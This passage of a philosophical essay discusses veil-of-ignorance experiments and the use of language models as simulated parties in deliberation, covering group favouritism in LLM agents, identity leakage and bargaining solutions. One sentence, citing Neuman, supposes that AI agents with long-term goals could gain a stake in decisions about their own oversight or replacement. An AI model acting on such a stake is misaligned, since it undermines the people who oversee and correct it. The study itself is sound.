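Most veiled participants told the assistant to help the worst-off, and in four of the five studies they were more likely to do so than informed participants. In the second study, with 776 participants in the analysis, the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were 2.6 times as high behind the veil. At that ratio, if half of an informed group chose this, 72 per cent of a veiled group would. The effect was similar in the third study, where participants moved a figure around a virtual field and collected the trees themselves.

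After the harvest, Weidinger and colleagues assigned each participant a field at random for another, hypothetical round and asked again which principle they wanted. The revealing cases were participants whose original principle had helped them the first time but would now help somebody else. In the second study, the following shares stood by their choice:

| Original choice | Veiled participants who repeated it | Informed participants who repeated it |
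|---|---|---|
| Help the worst-off | 66% | 30% |
| Collect as many trees as possible | 29% | 33% |

Participants who had chosen behind the veil were thus more loyal to the principle of helping the worst-off, but not to that of maximising the harvest.

Weidinger and colleagues took this as evidence for Rawls's idea that people would continue to endorse such a choice on reflection. Part of the gap may have a simpler explanation. Suppose that 30 people in every 100 always want to help the worst-off, while the other 70 follow their own interests. If all 100 know that they have poor fields, they all choose to help the worst-off, but only 30 per cent repeat the choice when they move to rich fields. Behind a veil, the same 30 people choose to help the worst-off, and perhaps 25 of the others join them as insurance. When these 55 people move to rich fields, the same 30 repeat the choice, which is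 55 per cent of the group. In this case, the veil raises the percentage by keeping most of the self-interested people out of the comparison, without changing anyone's convictions.

Weidinger and colleagues also found that the veil made people more likely to mention fairness when explaining their choice. In the first study, such remarks accounted for about 51 per cent of the variation in veiled participants' choices on one statistical measure, whereas attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5 per cent. However, participants wrote their explanations after choosing, and fairness is an easy justification to give for helping the worst-off. One participant wrote that, not knowing which field they would get, "I figured I might as well make it more fair for everyone". That could express concern for others or a wish to avoid a bad result for themselves.

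In the fourth study, participants knew that the other players were programs. The veil still made them more likely to help the worst-off, although no other person could benefit. In the fifth, Weidinger and colleagues called the options "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed only charts of their effects. They found no significant effect of the veil, but the study was fairly small, with 196 participants in the analysis, so it may have missed a real effect. If the wording matters, whoever describes the options to the parties can influence the result, as can whoever writes Rawls's list of principles.

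The participants had only two options, so nobody could choose the floor rule that Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups preferred. Weidinger and colleagues recommended testing such mixed principles, and cases where one party already owns the AI system. They said they would also like to see whether the results hold across more regions and cultures, in PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023).

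Weidinger and colleagues cite several earlier experiments, in countries including India, Poland and South Korea, as signs that veiled choices are fairly stable across cultures. But *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, which compares Western and Chinese participants without using a veil, cites evidence that Chinese participants judge such dilemmas more deontologically, giving more weight to rules about which acts are permissible. Participants in China might therefore begin the exercise that Huang and colleagues used with different opinions, and the exercise could change those opinions by a different amount.

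### Risk and concern for other people

The economists Shachar Kariv and Bill Zame tried to separate the two motives in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, a talk they prepared in 2009. They considered a person dividing money in three settings:

- Risk: the person divides money between two accounts, and a coin toss decides which one they receive.
- Social choice: the person divides money between themselves and a stranger.
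- Veil: the person divides money into two amounts, and a coin toss decides who gets which.

Kariv and Zame proved that, under certain conditions, a person's choices in the first two settings determine their choices in the third. The main condition is that if a person likes each of two outcomes at least as much as its replacement, they also like a coin toss between the originals at least as much as a coin toss between the replacements.

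Suppose that Erin cares half as much about a stranger's money as about her own. If she gets 80 and the stranger gets 20, the outcome is worth 80 + 10 = 90 to her. If the amounts are reversed, it is worth 20 + 40 = 60. Choosing an 80–20 division behind the veil is therefore like tossing a coin for 90 or 60. An equal division that gave each of them 45 would be worth 45 + 22.5 = 67.5 to her for certain. If Erin is neutral about risk, she prefers the unequal division, which is worth 75 on average, but if she looks only at the worst case, she prefers the equal one.

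It follows that a completely selfish person should choose behind the veil as they would between risks to their own money. Someone who gives the stranger's interests the same weight as their own should make the same choices behind the veil as when they divide money openly.

Kariv and Zame tested these predictions with people at UCLA and Yale Law School. Participants chose many times between accounts with different prices, so that putting money into the cheaper account produced a larger total. Most participants' choices were nearly consistent. Many selfish participants behaved alike in the risk and veil settings, as predicted, but a substantial number did not. Some participants who treated both people equally also didn't behave as the theory predicted. The results were preliminary, and one of the statistical tests was too weak to distinguish selfish participants from the rest.

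An experiment by H. Schildberg-Hörisch also suggests that risk alone does not explain choices made behind a veil. Weidinger and colleagues report that, behind a veil, her participants gave more priority to the worst-off when their choice affected other people than when it affected only themselves.

People's choices in Kariv and Zame's experiments ranged from utilitarian to Rawlsian. A designer who wanted the modelled parties to be as cautious as real people would therefore have no single attitude to risk to copy. Buchak's proposal to use the most cautious reasonable attitude is compatible with this range, but she still has to say which of these people's attitudes were reasonable.

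### From volunteers to ideal parties

Frohlich and Oppenheimer believed that experiments could succeed where philosophers had failed. Rawls and Harsanyi each tried to work out alone what a group would decide, and they reached opposite conclusions. A real discussion includes experiences and objections that one theorist might not think of. This is a good reason to consult a varied group, but it does not make the group's choice correct. Rawls's parties make a permanent choice about their liberties and life prospects. A student's willingness to risk a few dollars does not show that someone in that position should gamble. Frohlich and Oppenheimer acknowledged that their budget limited how far they could raise the stakes.

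Experiments with people can test the psychological claims that a theory relies on. The experiments with students show that groups can agree on an income rule without anyone enforcing Rawls's restrictions on what they know about themselves, and that most people do not see the difference principle as the obvious choice when they are uncertain about their income. The evidence that people keep to choices they made behind the veil is weaker, because participants in the harvesting studies gave up only an imaginary bonus by doing so.

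The veil in these experiments is closer to Harsanyi's than to Rawls's. The volunteers kept their religion, politics and tastes, and often knew their chance of getting each position. They also wanted the same thing, usually money, so they did not have to judge whether half the land would do more for a conservation body or for a housing association. None had a better fallback than the rest if the talks failed. An agreement between signatories with different values has to handle both such comparisons and unequal fallbacks.

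People also make mistakes about risk. *Cultural theory and political philosophy* argues that cognitive biases affect both how people reason behind a veil and the moral intuitions they use to judge principles. A designer could correct these biases in the modelled parties, but would then have less reason to expect them to choose as the volunteers did. Leaving the biases in would make the volunteers' choices a better guide to the parties' choices, but the parties would make the same mistakes.

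A designer who still wanted to follow the students would probably adopt the floor rule and then have to set the floor. The average floors at the North American universities were slightly above $10,000 a year, which Frohlich and Oppenheimer treated as the poverty level. A and B have no comparable benchmark, and raising their guaranteed minimum from 4 units to 28.6 would reduce A's share of the resource from nine tenths to two sevenths.

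## AI systems as the deliberating parties

The volunteers in these experiments could not forget who they were. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue it, has no income or religion of its own and can write as a farmer or a bishop when instructed to. A designer who uses such models as the parties has to supply an identity for a known-identity framing, and might hope to create a veiled framing just by leaving the identity out.

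### Parties that know whom they represent

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, gave a detailed plan for parties with identities in *A proposal for importing society's values*, a post on his blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. Leike (2023) wanted a way to settle questions such as how a chatbot should answer somebody who asks about abortion. A citizens' panel could debate each one, but a reasonably representative panel costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and an AI company may have millions of such questions. He proposed training a language model to imitate panels:

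1. Collect questions on which informed people disagree because of their values.
2. Pay people from varied backgrounds to discuss some of these questions, with an AI assistant to look up facts, and record the discussions and decisions. Each participant also writes a page or two about the experiences, politics and moral convictions behind their views.
3. Train the model to imitate each participant, given that participant's background text.
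4. For a new question, run several copies of the model with different background texts, let them debate, and combine their conclusions.

Leike used life stories because people in the same demographic group often disagree. The copies could combine their conclusions by debating until they reach a compromise, taking an ordinary vote, or using quadratic voting, which lets people cast more votes on the issues they care about most. A designer can prevent simulated voters from buying and selling votes, which real voters might do under a quadratic system.

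These parties know their values but may not know their bargaining position. A party given only B's background text would not know that B gets 4 units of utility if the talks fail. The designer would have to add this information before the party could bargain as Nash's parties do.

Other designers give their parties less information. *Democratic AI Constitution Round Robin Debate and Synthesis* instructs one model to represent liberals by promoting individual freedoms and social justice, and another to represent environmentalists by stressing climate action. These instructions give each party a case to argue, but they don't tell the environmentalist how much farmland to give up for a cleaner river. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizens' assembly in *Utility Engineering* (2025) and trained a language model to share the assembly's preferences, which reduced the model's political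 bias. Their simulated citizens had demographic profiles, the kind of description that Leike considered a poor guide to people's views.

*Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) suggests that language models could stand in for people missing from a deliberation, using survey data, demographic profiles or opinions they have already expressed. It recommends letting these proxies answer in their own words, because a fixed list of options cannot anticipate every concern. A proxy for the parent in the earlier example could then say that the designer's list of primary goods leaves out time for childcare.

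*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that keeps real people in the discussion. The team built it because citizens' assemblies are expensive and may not give everyone an equal hearing. Participants write down their opinions, and the system drafts several statements that the group might endorse. It predicts how each participant would rank the drafts and selects one by a simulated vote. The participants then criticise the statement, and the system revises it. Participants preferred its statements to those written by human mediators.

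The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* explains that earlier online platforms grouped people by their votes on short statements and made little use of their reasons. The Habermas Machine, which uses language models, can take those reasons into account. Its modelled parties only rank drafts. If a prediction about somebody is wrong, that person can object before the group finishes, which comes closer to discourse ethics than a fully simulated debate does.

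### Choosing principles for AI behind a veil

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, made the case for a veiled framing. He argued that even someone who had found the true moral theory could not convince everyone else of it by evidence and reason, so building it into a powerful AI would impose it on people who reject it. One fair alternative is to ask which principles people would choose for AI if they knew neither their place in society nor their own moral beliefs, a condition close to Rawls's thick veil.

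Gabriel expected such people to want AI to be safe and to rule out actions that benefit nobody. He was less sure that they would insist on opportunities for human control, but thought they might because they would know they had their own lives to lead. They might also oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. The strong form of this principle would require AI to benefit the world's worst-off people before anyone could call it aligned with human values. He thought the choice of principles would also depend on the technology, since a personal assistant and a system that helps to run hospitals need different rules.

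To introduce the harvesting experiments by Weidinger and colleagues, Google DeepMind (2023) compares this kind of choice to asking a friend to cut a birthday cake without telling them which slice they will get. The experiments tested one part of Gabriel's prediction on people. Gabriel's list is an informed guess about what people behind the veil would say, and he did not propose simulating them.

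Leike gave his simulated panellists identities, but he judged the whole process by asking whether he would accept it without knowing his place in society. He said this depended a lot on the alternative. Someone with little technical knowledge might distrust a technical answer to a problem that technology had caused, but they could at least read the debates, and most AI companies offered nothing as open. Yudkowsky had combined the two framings in a similar way in coherent extrapolated volition.

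### What a group label does to a language model

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) measures how language models behave with and without a group identity. In each experiment, Chen put copies of one model, called agents, into groups with arbitrary labels such as Blue and Gold, usually eight agents in two groups. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and kept a log of what it had given and received. Chen then asked each agent to make single decisions with the labels shown or hidden, and with or without the log. Favouritism is the points given to the agent's own group minus the points given to the other, so an 8–2 split scores 6.

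In one version of the task, the agent has to give all ten points away. In the other, it may keep some, so giving more leaves it with fewer points. The table gives results for five of the 18 models.

| Model | Effect of the label, no cost | Effect of the label, with a cost | Added effect of the log, no cost | Added effect of the log, with a cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
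| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 0.43 | 7.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 1.91 | 4.45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

When agents could not keep points for themselves, telling GPT-5.6 Terra which group it belonged to was enough to make it give nearly everything to that group. When agents could keep points, the effect of the group label shrank in every model that had shown a large effect, with the median falling from about 6 to about 2, and the log then had more influence than the label.

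Chen also replaced the real logs with invented ones. In all 15 OpenAI models, favouritism fell to about zero when the log showed groups treating each other equally, and agents favoured the other group when the log showed their own group doing so. Chen concluded that the agents were conforming to behaviour they had observed. If this carries over to deliberation, a party's conduct will depend on the transcript as well as on whom it represents. A party for the conservation body might seek a compromise at first, then turn partisan after reading a few speeches by other conservationists who refuse to compromise.

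GPT-6 Astra looks impartial in the table. It split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies after playing real rounds, but it responded strongly to an invented log of hostile groups. A designer who tested it only in friendly conditions could easily miss that response.

The wording of the task matters too. In the version without a cost, deleting the sentence "you receive nothing either way" cut the share of all-or-nothing splits from over half to a quarter. Rewriting the costly task in plainer prose removed the log's effect on GPT-4.1 mini, but the effect persisted in nine stronger models under every wording Chen tried.

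We can learn little about a veil from these results, because an agent with no label has not been told that it might belong to either group. It has less information about the people it is dividing points between, and it will not be assigned a position later.

### A proposed test of the veil

*Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) proposes a direct test of a veil. A model would answer the same questions about justice with no assigned identity, with a particular one (rich or poor, employer or worker), and after being told that it does not know which position it will occupy. Further versions would give it an equal chance of being each person, or a chance of being in each group based on the group's size. The abstract refers to data comparing people with models, but the draft reports no results, and Neuman describes the project as a research programme.

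The comparison is necessary because a model can give a Rawlsian answer without reasoning from behind the veil. It might recommend helping the poor because that is roughly the average opinion in its training text, because educated institutions write that way, or because later training rewarded answers that sound inclusive. Neuman suggests comparing models before and after that training to see which stage produces the tendency.

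He also suggests inventing societies of "Orins", "Belans" and "Taves", whose names carry no political associations. Another test he proposes makes the historically dominant group the poorest. A model that reasons from people's circumstances should help that group, while one that has learned which groups usually deserve sympathy may not.

The two-signatory example could serve as a further check. If we tell a model that it has an even chance of being A or B and should care only about its own expected utility, it should give the whole resource to A. If we instead withhold the chances and tell it to protect itself against the worst case, it should give A two sevenths. A model that recommends equal shares both times is not following either set of instructions, even if its explanation sounds fair.

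### Whether a party without ends can choose

Some philosophers doubt that anyone could choose from behind a thick veil. *How the Veil of Ignorance Grounds Sentientism* summarizes Michael Sandel's argument in *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice* (1982) that people cannot completely set aside the beliefs and convictions that make them who they are. Alasdair MacIntyre, in *After Virtue* (1981), held that people work out what is good for them from roles they already have, such as daughter or citizen of a particular town. On this view, a party with no ends would have no basis for preferring one principle to another.

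*How the Veil of Ignorance Grounds Sentientism* responds to the claim that people cannot forget themselves completely by noting that nobody reasons perfectly either, yet we don't give up reasoning. This is a fair answer, but it does not address the worry that somebody who did forget themselves completely would have no basis left for choosing.

Rawls answered that the original position was only a "device of representation". Reasoning as its parties would doesn't commit people to a theory of the self, just as playing Monopoly doesn't commit them to thinking they are landlords. The theorist gives the parties a wish for primary goods and works out what would follow from it, which doesn't require anyone to become a person without ends.

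This answer still works for a very simple program. A few lines of code can find the maximin division for A and B, and the code's only "end" is the one the programmer wrote down. But then the designer has already chosen the rule, so the parties have nothing left to deliberate about.

A language model has to fill in whatever its instructions leave out. If a designer tells a veiled party to seek primary goods, for example, the party may have to decide whether land for worship is one of them. Rawls could give an answer and defend it to his readers, but the model's answer will depend on its training, whether or not anyone intended that. Sandel's objection therefore becomes a practical one, because a party that isn't told its signatory's ends will draw on somebody else's. The signatories are entitled to ask whose ends the party is using.

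Neuman is more hopeful. He argues that a language model has no class, race or childhood to suppress, and contains representations of a vast range of people. It might therefore reach impartiality by combining identities rather than removing them, as Rawls did. Neuman calls this the "view from everywhere". But he grants that wealthy, literate and English-speaking people produced a disproportionate share of the training text. A model may have nothing to gain from a decision and still answer the question as those people would. If most of that text treats undeveloped land as wasted, a party with "no identity" will be biased against the conservation body.

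AI systems may not always lack self-interest. Neuman points out that AI agents with long-term goals could come to have a stake in decisions about oversight or replacement. The veil would then also have to hide whether the chooser was human or artificial.

### How an identity leaks

Suppose a designer builds one party from A's documents and another from B's, and tells each to seek the best result for the signatory it represents. The designer then deletes both names to create a veil, but the parties may still work out who they are.

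A party's values are the most obvious clue to its identity. A party that cares about losing a wetland can guess that it does not speak for the housing association. Leike's background texts would reveal even more, since a two-page life story identifies a point of view even without a name. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) uses survey data from South Korea's public deliberation on the Shin-Kori 5 and 6 nuclear reactors. The organisers released the data without names or contact details, which protects people's privacy, but a modelled citizen could still tell which side it was on from the remaining opinions.

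A clue does not have to be conclusive to change the result. Let p be a party's estimate of the chance that it represents A. If it maximises expected utility, it values a division at:

W = p × 100x + (1 − p) × 40(1 − x) = 40(1 − p) + (140p − 40)x

This rises with A's share as long as p is above 2/7. When p is 1/2, the party gives everything to A, as Harsanyi's observer does. Suppose it then notices that it uses a phrase four times as common in parties built from B's documents as in parties built from A's. Its estimate of p falls from 1/2 to 1/5, and it gives everything to B. If the phrase were only twice as common, p would fall to 1/3 and A would still get everything. The party built from A's documents may find clues pointing the other way. The two parties will then disagree, and a single chooser can no longer represent both.

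A party that follows maximin ignores such clues unless they rule out a position entirely, because the worst case stays the same as long as the party could be either signatory. This is a practical advantage of maximin, unrelated to fairness. But a party with good clues also has some idea of the probabilities, and Rawls used maximin partly because the parties had no knowledge of them.

Beliefs can also identify a party. In the earlier example, A and B made very different forecasts about a river. A party that sees both forecasts and agrees with A's knows that it resembles A. The designer could give both parties the same forecast, though that would also remove any bet the signatories might have wanted to make.

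Chen's experiments include a small case of leakage. Some agents kept favouring their own group after Chen hid the group labels, because they still saw individual handles such as "A7" and had learned from the log which group each belonged to. A control that gave the candidates fresh aliases showed that the agents had been recognising individuals. For GPT-4.1 mini, the log's effect fell from 5.95 points in societies with two agents per group to 3.49 points in those with nine, as the groups became harder to reconstruct from the names.

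A party could also identify its own side more subtly, through the modelling assumptions that Charlie Steiner raised in his comment on Garrabrant's post. A self-interested agent could choose a way of interpreting people's wishes that only it would approve of when its own wishes are interpreted that way. Suppose a party counts only the wishes that people would keep after a course in ecology. It then asks which signatory, interpreted this way, would endorse interpreting everyone this way. If only the conservation body would, the party has identified its own side without seeing a name.

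A designer could test for leaks by asking each party to guess whom it represents, or by swapping the source documents and checking whether the division changes. The surest remedy is to use a party built from neither signatory's documents and have it read both descriptions as an outsider. Such a party has no identity to discover, but it also lacks whatever the signatories hoped to contribute by being represented, and how it interprets the descriptions depends on its own training.

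### When the model misrepresents the person

An AI party that is told whom it represents may still portray them badly. Leike listed stereotypes among the drawbacks of his proposal, since language models learn harmful ones from their training text. He also thought it technically difficult to simulate people learning about a new subject and changing their minds, which is much of the point of deliberating.

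Neuman separates three degrees of imitation. A model can use the vocabulary that people associate with a group, or it can match the group's average survey answers. Deliberation needs the third degree, in which the model makes the same trade-offs as the people it represents, gives answers that vary as much as theirs, and reacts as they would when interests conflict. He cites Gabriel Simmons, who found that models given liberal or conservative identities produced moral arguments typical of each side. This finding is much weaker evidence about what the models would concede than about how they argue.

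Neuman recommends testing models on people whose circumstances suggest conflicting views, such as poor conservatives or wealthy members of ethnic minorities. A model that relies on stereotypes will probably base its answers on only one of these features. A sensible check would be to give the same questions to real people of each kind and compare both the average and the spread of their answers with the model's.

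Small errors can harm a party. Under the Nash solution, B would lose about 3 per cent of the resource if a model wrongly gave B the cautious utility function used earlier, and B might never learn why.

Leike suggested that designers could deliberately make simulated participants more willing to compromise than the people they represent, or to talk to groups those people would normally avoid, but he recognised that this makes them less faithful. He saw a similar problem with making them cleverer. Harder questions need better-informed deliberators, but people's values tend to change as they become more educated, so an improved model of B may no longer reflect B's values.

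Leike proposed asking the people whom the model imitates to rate how well it represents them. Comparing its decisions with those of real panels would test what matters more directly, but it is also the most expensive check because the panels have to be convened. He noted that a simulation can include people from subgroups that do not exist, such as an Asian trans man, born in Sweden in the 1950s, who likes the novels of Greg Egan. If nobody fits the description, the designer has no one to ask what the model got wrong.

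## Whether signatories would agree in advance to either framing

The result of a simulation binds the signatories only once they agree to accept it, and they usually know their own circumstances when they decide. A conservation body, for example, knows which land it holds and what it wants to protect, so it can estimate what each framing would give it before signing.

### Signatories who already know their position

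If A and B know which of them is which, they can compare the results of the earlier specifications with having no agreement.

| Specification | A's utility | B's utility | Who gains by signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 40 | 4 | |
| Maximin applied to utilities | 28.6 | 28.6 | Only B |
| Equal shares of the resource | 50 | 20 | Both |
| Nash solution | 65 | 14 | Both |
| Harsanyi's average utility | 100 | 0 | Only A |

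A will refuse the maximin framing and B will refuse Harsanyi's. Both gain from either equal shares or the Nash solution, but A prefers the Nash solution and B prefers equal shares.

The signatories therefore bargain over the framing already knowing who they are. If they bargain as Nash's axioms require, they will choose the framing that gives A 65 per cent. That division is the Nash solution among all possible divisions, and by contraction independence it remains the solution when the options are narrowed to a few that include it. Even if nobody offers a Nash framing, they can get the same expected result from a lottery with a 30 per cent chance of Harsanyi's framing and a 70 per cent chance of equal shares. Bargaining power thus decides whether the signatories adopt a veil at all, even though a veil is meant to keep bargaining power out of the result.

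In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock faced a similar problem when they asked how a group could choose its own decision rules. They pointed out that the group needs a rule for choosing the rule, then another for choosing that one, and so on without end. They escaped the regress by assuming unanimity at the constitutional stage, when the group settles its basic rules. In their view, the only real measure of an improvement is unanimous agreement. By this standard, neither Harsanyi's framing nor maximin is an improvement for A and B.

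### Rules that cover many decisions

Buchanan and Tullock also explained why people might accept a rule that will sometimes go against them. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, each member of a group weighs the harm they expect from decisions made without their consent against the time and effort of reaching agreement. The expected harm falls as a rule requires more people to agree, but the effort rises steeply near unanimity because each person can then hold out for a larger share.

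Suppose a group has ten members and *n* of them must agree before it acts. Each member expects to lose 12(10 − *n*) units from unwelcome decisions and *n*² units from negotiating. The total is 109 if one person can decide alone, 100 if everyone must agree, and lowest, at 84, if six must agree. A member who expects these losses will choose the six-person rule, knowing that the other members will sometimes outvote them.

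The best rule depends on what is at stake. Buchanan and Tullock give the example of zoning boards that need the consent of nearly all the neighbours before they rezone a piece of land. People want something close to a veto when a decision could take away their property, but accept looser rules for routine services. A and B could likewise let a simulated deliberation settle small, recurring questions while each keeps a veto over its main holdings.

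People also find it easier to agree on rules than on particular decisions, because they cannot tell whom a long-lived rule will favour. Buchanan and Tullock compare them to players who discuss the rules of a game before anyone has seen their cards. Their uncertainty is real, so no designer has to hide anything from them.

Suppose two signatories will divide 100 resources like the one in the example, and a fair coin decides each time which of them occupies A's position, with A's utilities and fallback. On average, each signatory receives a total of 5,000 units of utility under Harsanyi's rule and 3,950 under the Nash solution. A signatory does worse under Harsanyi's rule only if it occupies A's position in 28 or fewer of the 100 cases, and the chance of that is less than one in 100,000. The chance of doing worse is about 5.5 per cent with ten resources and one half with a single resource.

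Buchanan and Tullock say someone would support a rule designed to favour themselves only if several conditions held. They must be able to predict which questions will arise and how the generally efficient rule would settle some of them. They must also know of another rule that would treat them better on those questions, by enough to outweigh any losses elsewhere, and everyone else must agree to it. Few people know this much about a constitution that will last for generations. But with one known resource, A and B meet every condition except everyone else's agreement.

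The argument also fails when the same people expect to win every time. Buchanan and Tullock accepted that members of a dominant group would have no economic reason to give everyone else an equal part in government. They thought their theory had little relevance to a society divided into fixed classes or religious groups, one of which already had a clear advantage. If A expects to be in the stronger position in all 100 decisions, the length of the series gives it no reason to compromise.

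### When both would prefer Harsanyi's framing

Even when there is only one decision, the signatories may be able to agree if they do not yet know which position each will occupy. Two companies, for example, might sign before a survey shows whose methods suit the land. If the first signatory has a chance *p* of ending up in A's position, the second has a chance of 1 − *p*.

The calculation is the same as for the modelled party that found clues to its identity, except that here the real signatory is uncertain of its position. The signatory's expected utility rises with the share that goes to A's position if its chance of being in that position is above 2/7, and falls if the chance is below 2/7.

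| Chance of being in A's position | No agreement | Maximin | Equal shares | Nash solution | Harsanyi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 28.6 | 20 | 14 | 0 |
| 10% | 7.6 | 28.6 | 23 | 19.1 | 10 |
| 50% | 22 | 28.6 | 35 | 39.5 | 50 |
| 90% | 36.4 | 28.6 | 47 | 59.9 | 90 |
| 100% | 40 | 28.6 | 50 | 65 | 100 |

The first signatory prefers Harsanyi's framing to the Nash solution when *p* is above 2/7. The second prefers it when 1 − *p* is above 2/7, that is, when *p* is below 5/7. Both therefore prefer it when *p* is between 2/7 and 5/7, or roughly 29 to 71 per cent.

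The two results based on Rawls, maximin and equal shares, both give A's position less than the Nash solution does. A signatory would prefer either of them to the Nash solution only if their chance of being in A's position were below 2/7. The two signatories' chances add up to one, so they cannot both be below 2/7. At even odds, both would accept maximin over no agreement, but both would prefer the Nash solution to maximin and would like Harsanyi's framing even better.

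Signatories may not have long to agree on Harsanyi's framing. If the odds start out even, a survey result that is 2.5 times as likely if the first signatory will occupy A's position raises *p* to 5/7. Any stronger evidence makes the second signatory prefer the Nash solution. Signatories who want Harsanyi's framing should therefore sign before the survey, and each should be wary if the other has already seen some of the results.

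### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that utilities and fallbacks belong to the position, so either signatory would have A's utilities if it ended up in A's place. This is reasonable if the signatories are uncertain about soil or technology. It is much less reasonable if they differ in ultimate values, because a conservation body already knows whether it cares about wetlands and has no chance of becoming a housing association.

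When the signatories are uncertain only about their circumstances, they do not need interpersonal comparisons, because each can compare its own two possible futures on its own scale. Their choice still depends on how much good a share would do in each position. If both thought that any given share would do five times as much good in B's position as the example assumes, they would both want to give everything to B's position whenever *p* was between one third and two thirds.

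The signatories must also agree about the odds. If each thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of being in A's position, both will want to sign Harsanyi's framing, and one will do much worse than it expected. If each puts its chance at 20 per cent, both expect 28.6 from maximin and 24.2 from the Nash solution. Two pessimists could therefore agree on a Rawlsian result that two signatories with shared odds would never both prefer.

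Attitudes to risk can have the same effect. The table is for signatories who maximise expected utility. If both instead square the probability of the better position, as the cautious person in Buchak's example did, they rank the four specifications in the opposite order at even odds. They value maximin at 28.6, equal shares at 27.5, the Nash solution at 26.75 and Harsanyi's framing at 25.

Finally, the calculation assumes that both signatories will comply after they learn their positions. Under Harsanyi's framing, compliance requires an outside enforcer, as Binmore argued.

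### Uncertainty about one's own values

Uncertainty about position tends to shrink as people learn more. A recent contractarian argument relies instead on uncertainty about what the signatories will value. This uncertainty can remain even when they know their position exactly, because a person may become a parent or change religion, and an organisation's members may come to care about new things.

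The argument draws on the economist David Kreps, who explained in 1979 why people sometimes prefer a set of options to the single option they currently like best. Someone booking a restaurant for next week may choose one with a varied menu, even if another does their favourite dish slightly better. Keeping an option open is worthwhile when the chance of wanting it, multiplied by the loss from not having it, is greater than what is given up to keep it open.

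Suppose the conservation body and the housing association can either fix the use of their land permanently or allow some building with regular reviews, and each would lose 6 units under the second option. The conservation body thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it will one day want homes on part of the land, perhaps because its wardens can't afford to live nearby. If it couldn't build them, it would lose 50 units. Its expected loss from a permanent ban is 0.2 × 50 = 10 units, so it prefers the reviews. If the association has a similar reason to think it may one day want a wetland, perhaps for flood protection, the two can agree on the reviews while still disagreeing about how to use the land.

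This gives a signatory reason to preserve an option only if it makes sense in terms of something the signatory already cares about and the signatory could realistically come to want it and take it up. Since nobody can list all the options in advance, the agreement should also allow new ones to be tried for a limited time and then withdrawn. If a trial leaves something permanent, such as a building, a review can still prevent another from being built.

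A signatory that knows who it is but expects to change its mind has a selfish reason to want terms that serve more than its present aims. This is a prudential version of Rawls's point that people are free to revise their aims.

However, the argument doesn't remove the difference in bargaining power. A still has a fallback of 40 and B has one of 4, so the argument doesn't help them choose between equal shares and the Nash solution. A signatory that insists its aims will never change can also shift the burden of flexibility onto the other. Some signatories see a change in their values as a loss they want to prevent. A religious body, for example, may want to bind its successors to the faith, and would make concessions to close off options that a more uncertain signatory would bargain to keep.

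### Hypothetical and actual consent

Dworkin argued in *The Original Position* that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". In his example, the owner of a painting would have sold it for $100 on Monday because they did not know its value, but on Tuesday they discover that it is worth far more. Dworkin argued that a court could not fairly force the owner to sell for $100 on Wednesday just because they would have agreed to that price on Monday.

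If a designer tells A to accept maximin because A would have agreed to it behind a veil, A is in the owner's position. Dworkin distinguishes antecedent interest, which depends on what people know when they choose, from actual interest, which depends on how things turn out. Betting on a horse can be in your antecedent interest even if the horse loses. A party behind the veil may have an antecedent interest in maximin, but A knows more than that party, so its antecedent interest is different.

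Dworkin argues that ignorance changes what self-interested people have reason to choose, as well as stopping them from proposing unfair terms. A cautious principle may be the best choice for someone who knows nothing about their talents, although a talented person would do better under another principle that is not obviously unfair. To avoid this problem, he suggests an argument that would let the parties know everything about themselves, forbid obviously unfair principles, such as those that give special advantages to named individuals, and then show that everyone would gain from the principles that remain. A designer could build a known-identity framing this way if the signatories agreed on what was obviously unfair.

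Hypothetical consent counts in some cases. A doctor may give blood to an unconscious patient who would agree if awake, because the treatment is in line with what the patient wants at the time. An accurate known-identity simulation is closer to this case than a veiled simulation is, since it predicts what the signatory would accept in its actual circumstances.

But a simulated bargain also resembles another of Dworkin's cases, in which a card player wanted to play so badly that they would have accepted a rule if someone had insisted on it, but nobody raised it. That hypothetical acceptance gives the player no reason to follow the rule now. Likewise, B is not obliged to accept terms just because B would have given in to A in a negotiation that never took place.

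Dworkin treats actual agreements differently. If people contract in advance to settle disputes in a particular way, he considers the contract a strong reason to settle them that way, even if one person has misjudged their own interests. The owner of the painting would have no complaint after signing a contract on Monday to sell it at whatever price an appraiser named. A simulated deliberation that the signatories have agreed to follow can play the same role as the appraiser. The modelled parties' agreement is still hypothetical, but the signatories have to comply because they signed.

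Dworkin's objection therefore does not apply to an agreement the signatories have actually made. But it does mean that a designer who wants to bind A to a veiled framing needs A's signature, and A will refuse if it knows the result will be maximin. Signing also commits A only to the procedure described in the agreement. If the designer promised a thin veil and then let the parties infer whom they represented, A could fairly say it had agreed to something else.

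A long-lasting agreement will also affect people who never signed it, including the signatories' successors. Rawls's defenders can tell these people, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does, that anyone who rejects the result fails to live up to their own ideas of justice. That reply does not work against a successor who does not share those ideas.

### Whether the losing party would keep to it

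Rawls thought people should not make an agreement in good faith unless they could keep it even if the worst happened. He called the difficulty of keeping it the strains of commitment. He argued that utilitarianism imposes severe strains, because it may require people to accept worse prospects for their whole lives so that others can gain more. His own principles should be easier to keep, since they allow only inequalities that benefit the least advantaged.

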